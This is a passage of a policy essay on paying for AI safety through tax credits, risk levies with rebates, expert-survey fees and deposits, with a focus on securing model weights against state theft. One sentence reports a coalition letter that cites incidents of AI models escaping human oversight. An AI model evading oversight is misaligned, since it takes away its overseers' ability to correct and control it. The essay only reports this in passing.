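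Screening bags costs an airline 185. If the other airline screens, this avoids an expected loss of 200. If the other doesn't, screening reduces the expected loss by only 180, because an unscreened bag transferred from the other airline may still destroy the plane. So either both airlines screen or neither does, even though each expects to lose 280 if neither does.

A subsidy of just over 5 would make screening worthwhile whatever the other airline did. Once both had started, each would have reason to continue without the subsidy. A fine of the same size would work equally well, and nobody would have to pay it. The problem is worse in computer networks, where one infected machine can reach all the others. Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive to protect one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

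A developer faces this problem if a cloud provider or contractor can also access its weights. The public faces a related one when several developers have similar models. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has an 80% chance of stealing developer A's model and, independently, an 80% chance of stealing developer B's, which gives it a 96% chance of getting at least one. A subsidy that made only A perfectly secure would lower that chance to 80%, while one that also secured B would lower it to zero.

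### What each level of security requires

RAND's 2024 report sorted security for model weights into five levels, based on interviews with security and AI experts:

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys for staff |
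| 3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, a program to detect insider threats |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defense |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

At the time, RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the last two. Some thought the level 3 measures could stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

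The latest public evidence puts the leading developers near the middle of the scale. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). The newspaper got the ratings from two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, similarly guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3.

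The higher levels require much more than new equipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft standard for resisting an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, in shielded buildings that nobody could enter alone. They would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centers. Current AI chips also lack some of the necessary protections, and new hardware features take years to develop.

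The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A subsidy for buildings and chips would therefore have to start years before the danger became obvious.

Much of the cost of stronger security is lost productivity, which a tax credit for security spending would not cover. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on security equipment and staff, and the new measures slow its $5 billion research program by 5%, which costs it another $250 million. A 25% credit on the security spending would pay $12.5 million, or about 4% of the $300 million total.

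Even a lab that protected its weights perfectly could still have its research ideas stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of theft, noting that ideas can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that stole the ideas could train its own model more cheaply, so a security credit should also cover measures that limit what each employee knows.

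### Existing incentives for cybersecurity

Governments have tried several ways to pay for better cybersecurity. In 2013 President Obama asked the Treasury and two other departments which incentives would persuade companies to adopt a voluntary security framework. After they reported, the White House listed eight options to explore, which included grants and letting regulated utilities charge higher prices, but not tax credits.

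In 2018, Maryland began offering a tax credit for half of what a business with fewer than 50 employees spent on cybersecurity from qualifying Maryland sellers, up to $50,000 a year. The credit supported the state's security industry as well as the buyers. It rewarded the purchase itself, whether or not the purchase made the buyer harder to attack.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission took a narrower approach in Order No. 893 (2023), which rewards electric utilities for voluntary security investments. A utility can treat an eligible expense as an asset, recover the cost from customers over up to five years and earn a return on the unrecovered balance. On a $10 million expense recovered in equal parts over five years, a 10% return would bring in about $3 million, although some of that only compensates the utility for waiting to be repaid. The Commission had proposed a more generous option,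 an extra two percentage points of return on equity, but dropped it from the final rule.

The order preapproved two measures: joining a program that shares threat information and monitoring traffic inside the utility's own network. Utilities can seek approval for others case by case. An investment must materially improve security and go beyond what the law already requires, and the incentive ends if the measure becomes mandatory. In 2025 the Commission approved a standard that will require internal monitoring for many important systems, so the incentive for monitoring will gradually end.

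There appears to be little public evidence about take-up or results for either program, so they are more useful as examples of how to write the rules than as proof that such incentives work.

### Subsidy, mandate, contract or direct help

A mandate is the cheapest way to enforce basic security. In the model in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, firms spend too little on security because clients can't see how much they spend. A legal minimum corrects this, and so does making firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients. For model weights, a minimum at level 3 seems reasonable because it also protects the developer's own business. A minimum at level 5 would require security measures that no company can yet buy.

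Government contracts could enforce the minimum without a new law for the whole industry. RAND's third level already includes a federal standard for protecting sensitive information and a Defense Department certification scheme for contractors. An agency could require both from any company that sells it frontier AI. But a developer could avoid the requirement by giving up the contract, and the agency might pay more for the service.

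At the highest security levels, developers need help that money can't buy. A company can interview an applicant's references, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's ties to a foreign spy agency. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that adequate vetting may require classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Governments could also warn developers about software flaws that foreign agencies are exploiting.

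A subsidy is therefore most useful for helping developers move from level 3 to level 4, and for early work on the buildings and chips that level 5 will need. Developers can buy these things, but most of the added benefit goes to the public.

### A draft security credit

| Term | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Minimum | The developer meets level 3 at its own expense |
| Preapproved list | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, tamper-resistant chips and shielded facilities, with yearly updates |
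| Rate | 50% of listed spending above the minimum, in cash if the developer owes too little tax |
| Outside test | Testers whom the government assigns and pays try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights |
| Payment | Half after installation, half after the developer passes the test |
| End of credit | When the law makes a measure compulsory, or if the developer releases the weights to the public |

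The list settles most disputes over qualifying costs in advance, and the test checks that the purchases work together. RAND warns that strong protection in one place can't make up for a gap in another. If A buys an excellent vault but leaves a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server, a thief will take that copy, so the testers should look for every copy.

Testers should also start with an ordinary employee's account, and repeat the test with one layer of defense switched off. A developer that passes only with every layer working is probably not ready for state hackers, who may know of dozens of software flaws that the testers don't. The test results should stay secret.

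In the earlier example, suppose the $36.8 million that A would spend anyway is just enough to meet the minimum. A 50% credit on spending above the minimum leads A to spend another $25 million, of which the government pays $12.5 million. The chance of theft falls from 3.6% to 1.8%. If a theft would cost A and everyone else $4 billion in total, the extra security prevents about $72 million of expected losses. A 50% credit on all of A's security spending would produce the same improvement but cost the government $30.9 million.

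The 50% rate is lower than the 75% that the example would justify because nobody can estimate the harm to outsiders with much confidence. It also leaves A to bear all the losses from slower research. If those losses kept developers from applying, Congress could add a fixed payment for passing the test.

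## Combining a risk levy with rebates for safeguards

A feebate gets its money from the developers that do worst, whereas a security credit, like most of the instruments so far, is funded by taxpayers. Each developer pays a levy on the risk it creates, and the government returns the money to the same group under a rule that favors safer developers. The industry as a whole pays nothing, which can make a feebate easier to sell to voters and companies than a tax. Developer B, which could not use an ordinary credit for five years, would pay and receive cash like the other developers.

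### The formula

The simplest version returns the money in proportion to output. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, set out the formula for pollution, and it works the same way for a risk score:

net payment = t × r − (q / Q) × t × R

Here t is the levy per point of risk, r is the developer's score and R is the total of all scores. The developer's output is q, and the group's total output is Q.

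Suppose three developers have equal output and the levy is $100 million a point. Their scores add up to 9, so the pool is $900 million and each gets a third of it back:

| Risk score | Levy | Refund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 million | $300 million | gains $100 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $300 million | breaks even |
| 4 | $400 million | $300 million | pays $100 million |

If one of three equal developers cuts its score by one point, it saves $100 million in levy. But the refund pool also shrinks by $100 million, which reduces the developer's own refund by $33 million, so it gains only $67 million. In general, the gain is t × (1 − q/Q), where t is the levy per point, q is the developer's output and Q is total output. A developer with 60% of the output would gain $40 million. To give three equal developers the full $100 million incentive, the government could raise the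 levy to $150 million a point.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

In 1992, Sweden introduced a charge of this kind on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to acid rain and lung disease. It covered about 200 large boilers and furnaces at power stations, paper mills and other plants. Their operators paid 40 kronor (about $5) per kilogram emitted and had to measure emissions continuously. The government kept less than 1% of the money and returned the rest according to how much useful energy each plant produced.

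Monitoring cost too much for small plants, and taxing only large plants without a refund would have shifted production to the small ones. Industry would also have resisted a tax at that level without a refund.

NOx emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% within a few years. By 2007 they had halved, from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, according to *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009). There is good reason to credit the charge, because when Sweden extended it to smaller plants in 1996 and 1997, their emission rates were similar to those of the original plants in 1992 and began to fall at once. The Swedish environmental agency also estimated that its existing limits on each plant would alone have achieved only about a third of the early reduction.

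About a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing, because continuous readings let staff fine-tune the combustion. France's own charge on nitrogen oxides, introduced in 1990, had no measurable effect. It was set at about 1% of the Swedish rate and lacked continuous monitoring.

Total emissions from the Swedish plants under the charge, however, stayed at about 15,000 tons a year, partly because the scheme grew to cover some 400 plants and partly because they produced more energy. Refunding a charge in proportion to output rewards cleaner production without discouraging production itself.

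The Swedish charge also had the advantage of many participants. No owner ever produced more than 12% of the output, so every plant kept at least 88% of the incentive. *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience* (Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson, 2006) concludes that a refunded charge encourages firms to cut pollution about as well as a tax does when there are many producers.

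### France's charge and rebate on new cars

France set its charges and rebates in advance instead of sharing out whatever it collected. From January 2008, buyers of new cars that emitted little carbon dioxide received up to €1,000, or €5,000 for an electric car, and buyers of the most polluting cars paid up to €2,600. The government meant the scheme, called the *bonus-malus*, to pay for itself, but buyers responded more strongly than it expected. Cars in the class that earned a €700 rebate rose from about 20% of sales at the end of 2007 to nearly 50% in early 2009.

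The scheme cost €285 million in its first year. In February 2009 the government told parliament that it expected to pay out €473 million that year and collect €328 million (Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 28293*). The national audit court put the cost for 2008 to 2011 at €1.5 billion, according to the trade site Enerzine. Car makers added to the cost by designing models to fall just under the emission thresholds, according to *Practical lessons in vehicle efficiency policy* from the ICCT, a clean transport research group. In 2017 France replaced the steps in the charge with a smooth curve, so that each additional gram of emissions raised the charge.

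The scheme's budget was never stable. Conte, Dutronc-Postel and colleagues (2026), in *Le bonus-malus écologique*, report a surplus of €375 million in 2018 and a deficit of €604 million in 2024. They also estimate that about 80% of electric car buyers would have bought one without the rebate, and that the charge cut emissions per kilometer more than the rebate did. France ended the rebate in July 2025 but kept the charge.

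Worse, the scheme may have raised emissions. D'Haultfoeuille, Givord and Boutin (2011), in *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation*, used French car registrations and a travel survey to estimate which cars people would have bought and how far they would have driven without the scheme. The shift to cleaner cars saved about 80,000 tons of carbon dioxide a quarter, but the rebates also raised total sales by 13%, and building the extra cars released 232,000 tons. Including some extra driving, the net increase in emissions was 168,000 tons a quarter, or 1.2%. The long-run increase was 9% to 14%, because more cars stayed on the road. The published version, *The environmental effect of green taxation* (2014), also concludes that the scheme harmed the environment.

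Other researchers disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. An OECD paper, *Les politiques de taxes environmentales sont-elles utiles ?* (2021), estimates that the scheme in its first year cut emissions by 4.8 million tons over the cars' lifetimes, although its other costs outweighed that benefit. In *Winners and losers from the French feebate* (2022), an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, the economist Isis Durrmeyer finds that the average new car's emissions fell by 1.6% but total emissions from new cars rose. She adds that the environmental effect could be positive if the extra cars replaced older, dirtier ones.

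A rebate on safer AI products could fail in the same way. If it cut the risk per use by 10% but raised use by 13%, total risk would rise by about 2%. A feebate on developers should therefore apply to their total risk, and the refund should not make AI cheaper to use.

### What is harder with AI

Nothing measures an AI model's chance of causing a disaster the way a chimney meter measures a Swedish plant's emissions. Officials would have to build the score from expert judgment or safety tests, with all the difficulties of verifying results. Rating one developer a point too high would cost it $67 million and give each of its two rivals $33 million. Developers would dispute their own scores and send officials evidence against each other, some of it useful.

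A score that covers only some risks can also make the others worse. When Swedish plants cut their nitrogen oxide emissions, many released more carbon monoxide, ammonia and other pollutants, and that damage made up about 23% of the scheme's total cost. An AI risk score could likewise worsen the dangers it leaves out, as paying for test results can.

Besides weakening the incentive, having few developers discourages them from sharing safety methods. Suppose one of the three invents a method, and a rival copies it and cuts its own score by a point. The refund pool shrinks, and the inventor's refund falls by $33 million. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner show that refunds discourage firms from sharing innovations for this reason, whereas a plain tax does not. Discouraging sharing is a serious flaw, because much of the case for subsidizing safety research is that rivals can copy it.

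The three developers could also agree to do nothing. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 would produce the same net payments as scores of 2, 3 and 4, because the formula compares developers only with one another.

A fixed benchmark avoids these problems. If developers pay $100 million for each point above 3 and receive $100 million for each point below it, the payments start out the same. But now a developer that cuts its score by a point keeps the full $100 million and loses nothing when a rival improves. If the three developers scored 7, 8 and 9, they would pay $1.5 billion in total. The drawback is an open-ended budget, as in France. If all three cut their original scores by a point, the government would owe them $300 million. That might be worth the money, and Congress could limit the cost by lowering the benchmark on a schedule announced in advance.

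A levy might also prompt developers to relocate. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to shift computing to places with lower taxes. A refund gives a developer with an average score less reason to leave, because it pays nothing on balance. The refund does less to keep the riskiest developers, which would gain the most by leaving.

### What the refund should reward

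Useful energy was a convenient basis for Sweden's refund because paper mills and power stations both produce it. The closest equivalent for AI is probably sales. If each of the three developers sold $20 billion of AI services a year, an extra $1 billion of sales would earn one of them about $10 million in refunds, provided its risk score stayed the same. That subsidy for growth is small, but it would add to the pressure on developers already racing each other. A refund based on computing power would be worse, since it would directly reward larger training runs.

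Equal refunds for every developer would not reward scale, but they would attract companies that already pose little risk. A small newcomer with a score of 1 would pay $100 million and collect a quarter of a $1 billion pool, gaining $150 million. Sweden excluded nuclear plants from its nitrogen oxide scheme because they had no such emissions to cut.

The government could instead refund part of the cost of safeguards, as Norway's fund for nitrogen oxides does with pollution controls. A developer whose safeguard worked would then get a lower levy as well as the refund. The refund amounts to a tax credit financed by the riskiest developers, and it again gives developers a reason to relabel other spending as safeguards.

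Hagem, Hoel and Sterner find that refunds by output and refunds by spending both lead firms to rely too much on cleaner technology and too little on producing less. For AI, producing less could mean releasing models more slowly, which matters a great deal if speed is itself dangerous. The choice of refund rule can reduce the loss, though. In *Refunded NOx-Emission Payments Scheme*, Amundsen and Heimvik (2024) find that one of the two rules they compare can achieve the same results as the best single tax.

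A third option is to spend the money on research. France spent the revenue from its nitrogen oxide charge on pollution-control equipment and research. The charge failed, but it was so low that its failure is weak evidence against using revenue this way.

| Basis of the refund | What earns more money | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Selling more AI services | Officials can check sales easily | Rewards growth |
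| Safeguards | Spending more on protection | Pays part of the cost of becoming safer | Relabeled spending |
| Research | Proposing or backing good projects | Every developer can use the results | Projects that mainly help products |

For a handful of developers, funding research looks like the best of the three options. It doesn't reward scale, and a developer that shares its results doesn't lose a refund, but someone still has to choose the projects.

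### Fees from an expert survey

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a way to set and spend the levy. He argues that an AI disaster could cost far more than a developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to make the developer careful. Under his plan, every developer above a certain level of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would act as the insurer of last resort.

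American nuclear plants paid for similar government cover, but their fees depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully. Trout wants the fee to depend on the actual risk. Officials would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate its likelihood in regular surveys.

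To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The main part of the reward is

reward for an answer = log(actual share of respondents who gave it / predicted share)

Suppose the survey asks whether a training run of a given size has more than a 1% chance of causing a certain disaster. Respondents predict on average that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Because "yes" is more common than predicted, respondents who chose it earn ln(40/25), or 0.47 points, while those who chose "no" lose 0.22. The government pays respondents for their points, and they receive a second part of the reward for predicting accurately.

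People treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and the method relies on this. An expert who believes the answer is yes will therefore usually expect "yes" to be more common than people predict on average, and will expect an honest answer to earn the most. This holds only if the expert thinks that most of the others are honest too.

Developers have a reason to lie, since low risk estimates mean low fees. Trout suggests making the rewards much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. He would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. Developers would not be allowed to run their own survey of experts just beforehand, because knowing how others will answer defeats the method.

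Developers could still save money by colluding. Suppose the fee is $100 million per point of estimated risk, based on the average of 50 answers, five of them from developers. If all five understate the risk by 2 points, the average falls by 0.2 and each saves $20 million. Ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee reduces its saving only to about $16 million, because the other four also understate the risk. Using the median would help more, since a few extreme answers barely move it. Without an agreement, developers are tempted to exaggerate the risk instead, to raise their rivals' fees.

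The survey has an advantage over inspections because developers can report how dangerous they think a system is without revealing how it works. But honest answers can still be wrong, since experts have never observed an AI catastrophe. If they all overlook the same risk, the fee won't account for it.

### Matching the projects that developers choose

Trout would spend the fees partly on safety research, through a method called quadratic financing. Developers and research institutions propose projects, and each developer gives money to the ones it likes. The government then tops up each project until

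total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. Consider again the $100 million research program that would save each of five developers $60 million. If each gives $4 million, the square roots add up to 10, so the project gets $100 million, of which the government pays $80 million. If one developer gives $20 million and the others nothing, the government adds nothing.

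When five developers contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them brings the project about $5, so each developer acts as if it counted the benefits to all five. The government's 80% share is also the ideal subsidy when each developer receives a fifth of the benefit, and the formula gives that figure without anyone having to estimate the spillover. But the formula includes only benefits to the contributors, so it accounts for protection of the public only if safer systems earn lower fees.

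The formula is easy to exploit. A developer with $20 million to spend on its own favored project could contribute $4 million and secretly give four partners $4 million each to contribute in their own names. The project would then collect $80 million of public money. Five developers could also each pick a favorite project and agree that everyone will give $4 million to each of the five. They would spend $100 million in total and receive another $400 million for the projects. The government could reduce the top-up for companies that often fund the same projects, but with only five developers, that would also penalize those that honestly agree about which research matters.

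Trout acknowledges that both methods need more testing. He expects projects to need little vetting because developers will choose research that lowers their fees. That is too optimistic as long as the fees depend on expert opinion, because a project that impresses the experts could lower fees as much as one that reduces the danger. Technical reviewers should at least screen out capability research and check for hidden links between contributors.

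### Recapture and deposits

The levy charges for risk before anything goes wrong, whereas Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose recapturing tax benefits afterward. According to TaxProf Blog, their 2025 draft called for recapture if a developer had a significant safety failure after receiving the benefits.

Recapture is a sensible condition of a credit but a poor substitute for a levy, because the government can take back only what it gave. If Developer A has received a $25 million credit in each of five years, it has $125 million at stake, and a 1% chance of losing the full amount has an expected cost of $1.25 million. A reckless developer that never claimed the credit would lose nothing.

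A deposit scheme would apply to every developer. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) briefly suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety problems. They compare this to bottle deposits, which led people in Michigan to return 95% of bottles after a year. If something went wrong, the government would already hold the money, even if the developer had gone bankrupt.

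Suppose a developer with an 8% annual cost of capital deposits $500 million for two years, and the government pays 4% interest. The deposit costs the developer about $40 million even if nothing goes wrong. If the developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, the developer has about a 2% chance of forfeiting the deposit, which is an expected loss of only $10 million. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the expected harm to the public is about $2 billion, so the deposit makes the developer take into account about half a percent of that harm.

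Deposits are better suited to smaller failures that outsiders can confirm, such as the theft of model weights or the release of a model that had failed a required test. But they also give a developer a strong reason to hide an incident. The terms could weaken that incentive by having the developer forfeit a tenth of the deposit for an incident it reports promptly and all of it for one it conceals.

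## Getting a scheme enacted: subsidies, taxes and political support

Legislatures usually find it easier to pass a safety credit than a levy on risk, even though the credit spends public money and the levy raises it. Suppose Congress is choosing between a $125 million credit for Developer A and a $125 million charge on it. The credit costs about 80 cents for each of the roughly 160 million income tax returns filed, which is too little for any taxpayer to notice, but A certainly notices the full amount. The charge gives A a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while the people it protects never learn which accident it prevented.

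Tax credits also attract less attention than grants because they reduce revenue instead of adding to spending. Countries compete for the same companies, and subsidies avoid the risk that a developer will leave to escape a tax.

### Evidence from climate policy

In *Two-Thirds of Americans Think Government Should Do More on Climate* (2020), the Pew Research Center reported that 84% of Americans favored tax credits for businesses that capture carbon, and 73% favored taxing corporations on their emissions. The gap is modest, perhaps because the question was about taxing companies. In *Fighting Climate Change* (2022), Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. They found that green infrastructure programs were more popular than carbon taxes, even those paired with cash payments, and that support depended heavily on whether people expected their own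 household to lose.

Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 by 59% to 41%, although it would have paid for cuts in other taxes. In 2018 they voted 57% to 43% against a carbon fee that would have funded clean energy. Opponents of the fee, mostly oil companies, had spent more than $30 million. Canada returned about 90% of the revenue from its consumer carbon charge to households but still scrapped the charge in 2025. A levy on a few AI developers would not appear on anyone's fuel bill, so voters may be less of an obstacle than the developers.

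Congress has a similar record. In 1993 the House narrowly passed a broad energy tax, which the Senate replaced with a fuel tax increase of 4.3 cents a gallon. In 2009 the House passed a system of tradable emission permits, but the Senate never voted on it. Clean-energy tax credits did become law in 2022, but with no Republican votes. Congress's tax estimators first estimated their cost at about $270 billion over ten years. Most of the credits had no cap, and within a year the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated the cost of the law's climate provisions at more than $1 trillion.

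In July 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of this clean energy program, saving roughly $500 billion over ten years. Electric car buyers lost their credit that September. Wind and solar companies had to start building by July 2026 or finish by the end of 2027 to qualify, while nuclear power and carbon capture kept most of their support. Three years of subsidies had created some defenders, including 21 House Republicans who signed a letter supporting the credits, but nearly all of the 21 voted for the bill.

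Subsidies may still make taxes easier to enact later. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues, 2015) found that about two-thirds of the countries, states and provinces with a carbon price had first supported renewable energy in other ways. The paper argues that this support creates companies that benefit from stricter policy later. A wind company, for example, has reason to lobby for a carbon price because it hurts coal plants. But the figure covers only places that ended up with a carbon price, so it leaves out those that stopped at subsidies, as the US government has.

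The mechanism also fits AI poorly because a safety credit would go mostly to frontier developers, which a later safety law would bind. Independent evaluators and makers of security equipment are more like the wind companies, since compulsory testing would bring them customers. If Congress wants a subsidy to build support for later rules, it should make sure some of the money reaches them.

### What economists dislike about subsidies

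Subsidies cost revenue. If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, a $125 million credit costs it an extra $31 million. A levy that raised $125 million would let Congress cut other taxes and avoid a $31 million loss, so the two policies differ by $62 million, not counting their effects on safety.

Subsidies can also enlarge the industry that creates the risk. Suppose a new developer would spend $500 million a year on safety work and lose $100 million a year overall. A refundable 25% volume credit would pay it $125 million, turning the loss into a $25 million profit, so the developer would enter the race. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spreading resources over more firms raises the danger. The effect is probably small in practice, because training and running frontier models costs billions, far more than the credit would provide. Congress could also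 recover the credit through a levy on the same companies, which would remove most of the subsidy to entry.

A credit pays for work that firms would have done anyway, though paying it only on spending above a fixed base deals with much of that problem. Lobbying is harder to prevent, because companies that receive a credit will argue for renewing and widening it whether or not it works.

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centers and electrical grid equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*. The rate was then 25%, and Congress had already raised it to 35% for equipment that enters service from 2026. OpenAI argued that the change would lower the cost of capital and speed up construction. It did not ask for direct subsidies for itself in the filing. Widening the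 credit would probably require Congress to act.

A 25% credit on a $10 billion data center would be worth $2.5 billion, 20 times Developer A's safety credit under the volume design. The company would receive that money whether it used the chips for safety research or to train a more capable model. If Congress granted both requests, the combined policy would mostly subsidize computing power, which can raise risk when developers race.

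### The 2025 attempt

In March 2025, Axios explained the push for a safety credit by noting that Republicans had almost no interest in new rules for the AI industry and would accept financial incentives more readily. A credit also had a procedural advantage, because budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes. Senators can strike out provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, which would probably exclude a safety mandate but not a tax credit.

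The final law did not include the credit. The main fight over AI in that package was about a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. The law instead let developers deduct research and equipment costs faster, with no safety conditions.

The credit's sponsor has since changed its emphasis. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory, enforceable government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Their letter, which does not mention a tax credit, cites incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight and argues that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow.

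### Arbel's argument and the politics of late 2026

Arbel argued in April 2026 that rewards suit a period when the White House and industry lobbyists resist new rules, because senators can vote for a tax credit without having to defend restrictions on American companies. He says incentives "foreclose nothing" and expects them to improve later rules, because subsidized research would produce tests and working practices that legislators could require. Even without a new statute, courts might treat those practices as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases.

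His description of the White House still holds. In September President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation with burdensome rules (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Later that month six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

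Congress has moved further toward rules than Arbel's argument assumes. Several bills have sponsors from both parties:

- Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems.
- Representatives Lieu and Moran would require a "kill switch" that a person can activate.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced in July 2026, would create national rules for advanced AI based on risk.

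Senate negotiators considered a draft that would go further, giving developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks and letting the government seek to block some releases, with a role for the federal courts (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19 (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

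None of these bills has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, and the committee chair, Ted Cruz, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

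Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Senate Democrats are already debating how to pass AI rules quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). But most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Arbel was right that rules would be hard to enact, but it's no longer true that few politicians want them.

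### Taxes return to the agenda

Tax proposals have multiplied too. In May, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy that AI data centers use, according to her office's *Warren for TIME* (2026). In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to stop certain data centers from deducting the full cost of equipment at once. In August, a white paper from the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) proposed ending existing investment incentives for data centers and adding an excise tax. Senator Ron Wyden, who is behind it, is in line to lead the committee when his party takes control.

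Ending the immediate deduction could matter more to Developer A than a safety credit. At a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate, deducting $10 billion of chips evenly over five years instead of at once would cost A about $290 million in present value, more than twice its $125 million volume credit.

These taxes have aims other than safety. The white paper cites higher energy prices, depleted resources and workplace disruption, and Warren wants to spread the gains from AI. A tax on electricity or equipment would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. It might slow development somewhat by making computing more expensive, but it would not reward developers for better safeguards.

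Opponents cite competition between countries. The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes on investment, warns that the data center proposals could drive AI investment overseas. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings study that compares taxing AI computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. This is a good objection to a tax meant only to raise revenue, but it is weaker against a charge for danger to outsiders, which may be intended to reduce some activity.

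Leddy, writing for Thomson Reuters, reports that experts from across the political spectrum want the tax code to treat AI neutrally. A tax credit for AI safety would deliberately depart from neutrality, so its supporters would have to show that safety work has unusually large benefits for other people.

If Congress enacts a data center tax, it could let developers use a safety credit against that tax. Suppose Developer B owes no income tax but owes $200 million in data center tax. It could use its whole $125 million credit at once, without needing a refund or a buyer for the credit. The combination would also be easier to defend to voters, because companies would receive a discount on a new tax instead of a payment.

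### Does a subsidy help or hinder regulation?

Arbel's example of seat belts gives some support to his view that the two are complements. Volvo made the three-point belt standard nine years before federal law required seat belts in new American cars, so the government could require something that already worked. But most people did not benefit until states began to make wearing a belt compulsory. In the early 1980s, before those laws, only about one in seven American drivers wore one.

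The opposite view is that a subsidy reduces the pressure for stronger action. Members of Congress have limited time, and a popular credit lets them say they have dealt with AI safety. The accord already gives opponents of regulation a similar argument, although, as Gan notes, its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A credit could also become part of a bargain in which states lose the power to regulate AI. The September letter asks Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

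The terms of the credit can make this worse. A sensible credit excludes work that the law requires, so each new duty takes money away from the recipients. If a new law made $200 million of A's $500 million of safety work compulsory, A would lose $50 million a year of volume credit, which gives it more reason to oppose the law. Under a credit above a fixed base, A receives only $25 million in total, so it has less to lose. Congress could also weaken opposition by continuing to pay for two years after a duty takes effect. In the volume example, this would cost $100 million for work that A had to do anyway, which may be too much.

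Now that binding bills are under negotiation, a credit passed alone is more likely to displace regulation than it was when Arbel wrote. It would fit better inside a safety bill, where it could pay for work above the legal minimum. If no safety bill can pass, a small, short-term credit is still worth trying, provided that it does not override state laws.

### Scoring, end dates and evaluation

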